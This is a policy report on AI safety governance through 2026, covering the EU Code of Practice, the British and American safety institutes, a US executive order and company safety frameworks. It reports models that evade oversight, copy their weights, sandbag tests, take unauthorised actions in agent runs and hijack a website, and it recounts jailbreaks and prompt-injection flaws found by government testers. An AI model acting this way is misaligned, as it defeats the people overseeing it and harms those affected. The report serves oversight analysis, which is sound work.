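- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
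- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

These duties are binding but short, and phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity" leave much undefined, so the Code supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the duties and must convince the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

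The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under that chapter at any time.

### Who wrote the safety chapter

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The chairs for safety were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who are named on the cover of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Samwald's group dealt with risk assessment, Bengio's with technical safeguards and Schaake's with company governance.

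Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, was the only one of the three known worldwide for warning about catastrophic risk. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was better known for her work on the political power of technology companies, and Samwald for research on AI in medicine.

Several of the six vice-chairs also came from the AI safety community or close to it. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced models. Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI safety institute, and Daniel Privitera was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The others were Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. Some safety advocates therefore drafted the text themselves in Brussels, within limits set by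 the Act and subject to the Commission's approval, whereas in California advocates sponsored bills that legislators then cut.

### What developers promise

The final text, available as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. They roughly follow the life of a model.

A developer must first write a safety framework. The framework must set out when the developer will run quick tests during training, how it sorts risks into tiers and which safeguards each tier requires. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its current models. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The developer must reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident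 or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

Next, the company identifies the risks. It compiles its own list under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights, and must always add four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

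The company then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly in tests. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks.

The fourth commitment requires the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the company defines measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risks again.

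This is the closest equivalent in force anywhere to the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that California and New York dropped. Its weakness is that the company sets its own criteria, much as under SB 53. But the Code also requires the company to justify those criteria to a regulator, explain why it considers the risks acceptable, and state what conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

The fifth commitment requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The security commitment requires a company to protect unreleased model weights against insiders and against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That is a serious standard, but well below the 2023 demand for security strong enough to stop state hackers. A company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, which could include states. The security commitment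 does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model with its test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter one at once. The company does not need to wait for approval, so the Code involves no licensing. The public sees much less, because the company has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

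The eighth commitment covers who is responsible for risk. A large company, for example, should assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The tenth commitment requires companies to keep records, some of them for ten years.

### Outside evaluation and serious incidents

The Code has no separate commitment on outside evaluation and covers it mainly in an appendix. A company must have independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk before release, and must give them enough time and access to do it properly. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

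After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

An evaluator under the Code tests what the model can do, which an auditor in Illinois does not, so a company could pass one check and fail the other. The Code also mentions using outside auditors, but only "as appropriate".

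For serious incidents, the ninth commitment sets deadlines that depend on the harm and run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
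| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report that analyzes the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

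### Loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because it is one of the four specified risks, every developer covered by the chapter has to write scenarios for it, test for it and set risk tiers, even if the developer thinks the idea is too speculative to examine.

Under the code, companies should consider sources of risk that include a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research, and any tendency to seek power or collude with other models. The security rules treat a model as a possible insider threat and call for isolated environments to stop it from copying its own weights elsewhere.

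California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt. But OpenAI has signed the Code, whose five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks applies even if nobody is hurt, so it probably did have to tell the AI Office. OpenAI would have a fairly good argument that a break-in with limited damage is not a serious incident. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over competing readings, and the Act defines a serious incident by its effects on people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The same doubt applies to the German website that OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked in May. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported either case, because EU law keeps such reports confidential.

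Even if neither event was a serious incident, each could count as a near miss. Unlike SB 53, the Code has a rule that companies must consider near misses when they review their frameworks and update their model reports.

### How the text changed between drafts

The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 safety commitments, and the final text has ten. This reduction matters less than other changes, because most of the missing six became parts of other commitments. For instance, the yearly review of the framework moved into the first commitment.

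| Measure | Earlier draft | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 in the third draft | 10 | Mostly merged |
| Core list of risks | Six in the first draft | Four | Weaker |
| Decision to proceed with a model | Company uses its risk assessment to "inform" the decision (third draft) | Company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Stronger |
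| Outside evaluation before release | Independent risk assessments, including model tests (third draft) | Independent model tests | Weaker |
| Security of model weights | At least level 3 of 5 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, with higher levels to follow (third draft) | Company's own goal, which must cover insiders and non-state hackers | Weaker |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Separate commitment not to retaliate (third draft) | One example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |

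The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as separate risks, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In the final text, discrimination is an example that companies should consider when they compile their own lists, and automated research is a possible source of risk, including loss of control. This narrowing hurt digital rights groups most. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that discrimination and privacy had dropped off the core list even though the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The catastrophic risks all stayed on the list, so for AI safety advocates the change was arguably a gain in focus.

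The requirement for outside evaluation changed from draft to draft. The think tank interface (2025) wrote in March that mandatory assessment before release remained "fiercely contested". Technology trade bodies called the third draft's version burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, noted at the time that this draft was stronger than the second because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The final text narrowed the requirement's scope from risk assessments to model tests but kept the requirement, which did not survive in California or New York.

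Marcus concluded overall that the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first". She thought the draft relied largely on what companies already did or had promised to do, and would serve more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. That criticism still fits much of the final text, but it applies less to the stricter rule on when a company may proceed.

### The charge of privileged access

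In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, alleged that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafting. It complained mainly that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far less chance to make their case.

The chairs held workshops for developers and listed them in the third draft among the main features of the process. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), developers would get more workshops in the last round, and the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations to extra ones. This suggests that those groups had not had the same opportunity before.

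The chairs described a much more open process, in which hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. They said the AI Office had chosen them partly for their independence and lack of financial interests. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. In their closing statement, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not address the charge.

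The chairs have some defence under the Act, which invites developers to help draw up codes and assigns civil society a supporting role. Drafters also need to know whether a company can do what they ask. The number of submissions is a poor answer to the charge, however, because a written comment counts for much less than an hour with a drafter. The changes between drafts only partly fit the charge. Companies got narrower outside evaluation and a looser security goal, but both remained, and the final text ties companies' release decisions more closely to their own findings.

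### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small companies whose models probably do not carry systemic risk, so signing the safety chapter placed little burden on them. Which of the few leading developers signed therefore matters more than the total.

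Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. All three must still meet the Act's duties for any model in its scope that they release in Europe, and releasing the weights openly does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

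Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. At least one leading developer therefore found rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than rules on training data. This fits the view that the safety chapter is fairly close to what such companies were already doing.

### What the omnibus law left alone

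In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to begin in August. The Commission refused, and the duties began on time.

The Act came under pressure again when the EU negotiated the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

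All of these changes concern AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models they are built on. The Commission's announcement lists no change to the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on the original date. The omnibus therefore seems to have left the systemic-risk duties intact while delaying a much larger part of the Act. This counts as surviving a serious attempt to remove them, although most of the pressure in 2026 was on the high-risk rules.

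The scope of the duties could still shrink. The chairs warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10^25 operations and urged the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules would apply only to the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. A higher threshold could be a reasonable update or could release some developers from the rules, depending on where the Commission sets it.

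### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only encourage developers to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet act on every model in use.

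The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Borak also noted that the requests followed the hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

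Mondaq reports that the Commission sent companies two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and summaries of training data, though press reports often say these companies were questioned about safety. They had published no summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The other set asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

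In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to the requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not by themselves establish that anyone broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure for these tests and for cases that may end in a fine. By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or formal proceedings against any developer under these rules.

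The AI Office had meanwhile opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. The whistleblower channel partly meets a request from the Code's chairs, who had worried about gaps in legal protection. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their managers.

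It is hard to tell whether the Code has changed what developers do, because they send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office in confidence, and the largest signatories had frameworks before the Code existed. The clearest evidence would be a company delaying or restricting a model because it could not justify the risk to the AI Office, but no developer has publicly given that reason.

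Much will depend on whether the AI Office has enough staff to challenge a company's reasoning. In July 2025, the chairs asked for it to have 200 staff, including 100 in its safety unit. In 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it had 140, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs also complained of slow recruitment and low pay, and described Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, as the better employer.

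## Government AI safety institutes and their international network

Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute in November 2023, and a year later they helped set up an international network with ten members. Outside the EU, the institutes are the closest governments have come to meeting the 2023 demand for official testing before release. Both institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute is well funded and still studies how models might escape human control. The American one has agreements with more developers than before, but it is small, has no permanent director and has lost influence to the White House and the intelligence agencies. Neither institute can delay a release or require a developer to submit a model.

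### Founders, staff and money

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for slowing the race towards very powerful AI. Its advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who ran a non-profit studying how to keep AI systems under control. At the Bletchley summit the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its research director. Jade Leung, a co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI who had also worked at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer.

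The institute's stated mission was to keep Britain and humanity from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do basic research and share what it learned. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator.

The Biden administration announced its own institute in the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. In both countries, members of the AI safety community did much of the early technical work. This is a stronger form of influence than their earlier meetings with ministers, but it lasts only as long as governments keep hiring such people.

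Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The institute still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That would put the British budget at roughly $80 million, though Britain has far fewer leading developers to test.

### New names in 2025

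In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

Campaigners against discrimination lost more from this change than people worried about catastrophe, much as they did when the drafters of the EU Code shortened its list of risks. The institute continued its work on loss of control. In July 2025, five months after changing its name, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. It is unlikely that the institute would have started this fund if it had given up on the original problem.

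The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies, neither of which safety advocates had sought.

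Even so, testing continued and sometimes led developers to fix problems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known method of manipulating the model could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

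CAISI also gained partners. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these reviews continue the process that began under Biden and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Their scope is narrower than the founders' idea of safety, but it includes most of the misuse risks advocates listed in 2023.

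### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed the network following a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

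| | At the founding, November 2024 | After the renaming, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Stated purpose | A common technical understanding of AI safety risks and ways to reduce them | Shared methods for measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do |
| Leading member | United States, as chair | United Kingdom, as coordinator |
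| Members | Ten | The same ten |

The network's new purpose no longer mentions reducing risks. MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* called the decision a change of mandate as well as name. The British announcement linked the network's work to public trust, which it called vital to AI adoption.

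The network had always spent much of its time on measurement. In one joint exercise, led by Singapore's institute and published in 2025, members tested whether the safeguards of two openly available models worked in ten languages, including Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with violent crime, breaches of privacy and other harms, or that tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model then graded the answers. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI grader was not reliable enough to replace the human reviewers. Governments that tested only in English would have overrated these models' safety. Because anyone could download the two models, the exercise did not show whether the network could get access to an unreleased one.

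The members' discussions became even more technical after the renaming. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that testers should set clear objectives, publish enough for others to repeat a test, state their uncertainty and check for faults in the results. They did not settle whether a test needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real-world harm, which would be surprising for a body devoted to safety.

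The network completed its first guidance document at a 2026 meeting in Seoul, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how outside evaluators can choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities. In a companion piece, Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but wanted evaluators to withhold test questions on weapons and hacking. Members are evidently still concerned about dangerous capabilities. The guidance is not binding, but auditors in Illinois and evaluators under the EU Code need standards of this sort and could use it.

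### What the British institute found in 2026

Two evaluations from 2026 illustrate the British institute's work under its new name. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too good at hacking for general release. The testers built a simulated company network and asked the model to take full control of it. This required 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

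Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, between about 11 and 60 per cent by a standard calculation if the attempts were independent. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

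An evaluation of this type measures what a model can do when someone asks. In August the institute reported on behaviour closer to the Hugging Face breach, where nobody had asked for the attack. It found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 4 to 14 per cent. That rate would be tolerable in a chatbot but is far more worrying in a system that a company runs thousands of times a day with access to the internet.

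The April test concerns an attacker who misuses a tool, so a body that dealt only with ordinary security could have run it. The August report is harder to classify as ordinary security work because it concerns models that act without permission. The institute's founders feared this problem in 2023, and the institute was still measuring it 18 months after it stopped using the word "safety".

### Testing with the developer's consent

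The institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading laboratories had not given the British institute access to models before release, although they had promised at Bletchley to cooperate. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI shortly before their release.

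Since then the largest developers have mostly cooperated, partly because they get free expert testing that they can cite in their system cards. They may also prefer voluntary testing to binding regulation. ABC News notes that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Because testing is voluntary, developers also control its timing and scope. A developer can hand over a model only a few days before launch, withhold a version without safeguards, or ignore the results. Davis Wright Tremaine says the British and European institutes directly oversee the most advanced models, but this is wrong for Britain. The EU is the main exception to voluntary testing among the network's members, because its AI Office can demand access and order a company to reduce a risk. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos Preview off general release.

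### The executive order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration was worried enough about AI hacking to want to examine new models itself. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a reduced version on 2 June. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the two notable changes were that the government's period of early access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30 and that the commerce secretary was added to the officials to be consulted.

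The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary procedure with several steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides.
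3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. Press accounts often wrongly count them back from the public release. The order is otherwise modest. Its classified test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. The order also rules out using this procedure to create any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

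The order assigns no role to CAISI, the body with the most experience of such tests. It mentions CAISI's parent institute, NIST, only as the channel for consulting the commerce secretary. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the reviews might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which would be sensible, but the NSA has the authority to decide.

Little is known about how the procedure works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised it by the start of August. The administration kept it confidential. Neither side has to publish a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked the White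 House to release the framework, so far without success.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could easily train models to pass a published test. Secrecy about who reviews the testers' work is harder to defend. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would restore some of the civilian agency's lost role.

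### How Washington took a model offline

Ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory clearance under the new procedure, his administration stopped distribution of two models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, would need an export licence to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it took both models offline. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026).

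The cause was a reported way round Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it. Anthropic disputed how serious it was but added a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

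If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. Nothing suggests that their testing caused the suspension, but it seems to have helped end it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had needed to. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), complained that the suspension was not based on formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. Outsiders could reasonably doubt the administration's motives, because it was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk in March.

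The episode shows that the United States can delay a model. The delay lasted 18 days, a larger effect on a release than any state law has had. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also limited the first rollout of GPT-5.6 after a similar government request, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. Safety advocates had asked for tests, published thresholds and a decision based on them, but in June 2026 the government made the decision first. If it uses its power this way, it could as easily punish a company that has displeased the administration as stop a dangerous product.

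### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office, so none of the named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

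The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That review could lead to federal incident reporting, one of the demands made in 2023, but the Force can only recommend it.

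RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. CAISSI was an obvious choice for this work but was passed over. It already tests for the first two, and Britain's institute works on all three. Clayton said the meeting also set out how to implement the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House. The administration has not explained who will check whether the companies keep to it. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department added its own task force in November, which will work with Clayton against foreign and criminal misuse.

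CAISI was poorly equipped to compete for this work. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

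Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress inconvenient findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but an unpublished finding about a dangerous model is of little use to anyone outside the government. The centre had already stopped publishing before the new arrangement.

The centre is still working. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test developed in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. Scale tried it on about 30 advanced models, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The institute's founders wanted this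 kind of evidence, though a company had to publish it.

### A lost mandate or a new name

Those who think governments removed safety from the institutes' mandate can cite all three new names, and they have much more evidence in the United States. CAISSI has the same budget as in 2024, although models have become far more capable. It publishes less and is less independent, and the NSA was given the main decision on which models need review. An American official who wanted to warn the public about a model would find it harder in late 2026 than in 2024.

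The view that capacity grew under other names is mostly right about Britain. The institute kept its experts, its funding and its interest in loss of control, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It has also outlasted the prime minister who founded it and a change of governing party. For safety advocates, dropping "safety" from its name was a small concession for an institute that can build a 32-step attack simulation and publish the result.

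In the United States, government capacity grew too, though much of the growth was outside the institute. More developers submit models for review than in 2024, and officials have shown that they can hold a model back. Officials now use these powers mainly to protect national security and the American lead over China, so the safety community has less say over them than it had over the institute when Christiano ran its safety work.

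The institutes have survived and have had a fair amount of influence on what developers do, since developers have fixed flaws the institutes found. However, they cannot force anyone to act. For now, a British or American institute that finds a dangerous ability can only tell the developer, and what happens next depends largely on the developer's own safety framework. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would give the Commerce Department a formal role.

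## AI companies' own safety frameworks

The safety framework is probably the AI safety community's most widely adopted proposal. A non-profit devised it in 2023, the leading companies adopted it within a year, and state legislators later based laws on it. The companies have since covered more risks and published more about them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reserved the right to do less if their competitors do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless interrupted training, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. Most of these steps followed incidents and had little to do with thresholds set in advance.

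### How a framework works

A developer starts by naming abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as giving an untrained person real help with a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each ability and designs tests to show when a model is getting close. It also decides what protections a model at the threshold needs, usually filters and monitoring against misuse and better security for the model's weights. If a model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready, the developer promises to wait until they are. Without that promise, a company could test its models carefully and still release them whatever the result.

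The idea came from METR, the non-profit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer specify how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing to deploy or scale up would be too dangerous. METR thought widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. But it expected voluntary commitments not to be enough and presented them as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves, so later disappointments with the frameworks do not refute the proposal.

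### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It covered large-scale devastation from misuse or from models acting against their designers' intentions. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement Anthropic addressed to British policy, called the commitment to "pause the scaling" or delay deployment perhaps the most notable aspect of Anthropic's policy. The commitment applied whenever Anthropic could build a more capable model but could not yet follow the safety procedures for that model's level.

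OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind dates its first Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Only one company had such a framework eight months before the Seoul summit. No government could enforce the commitments.

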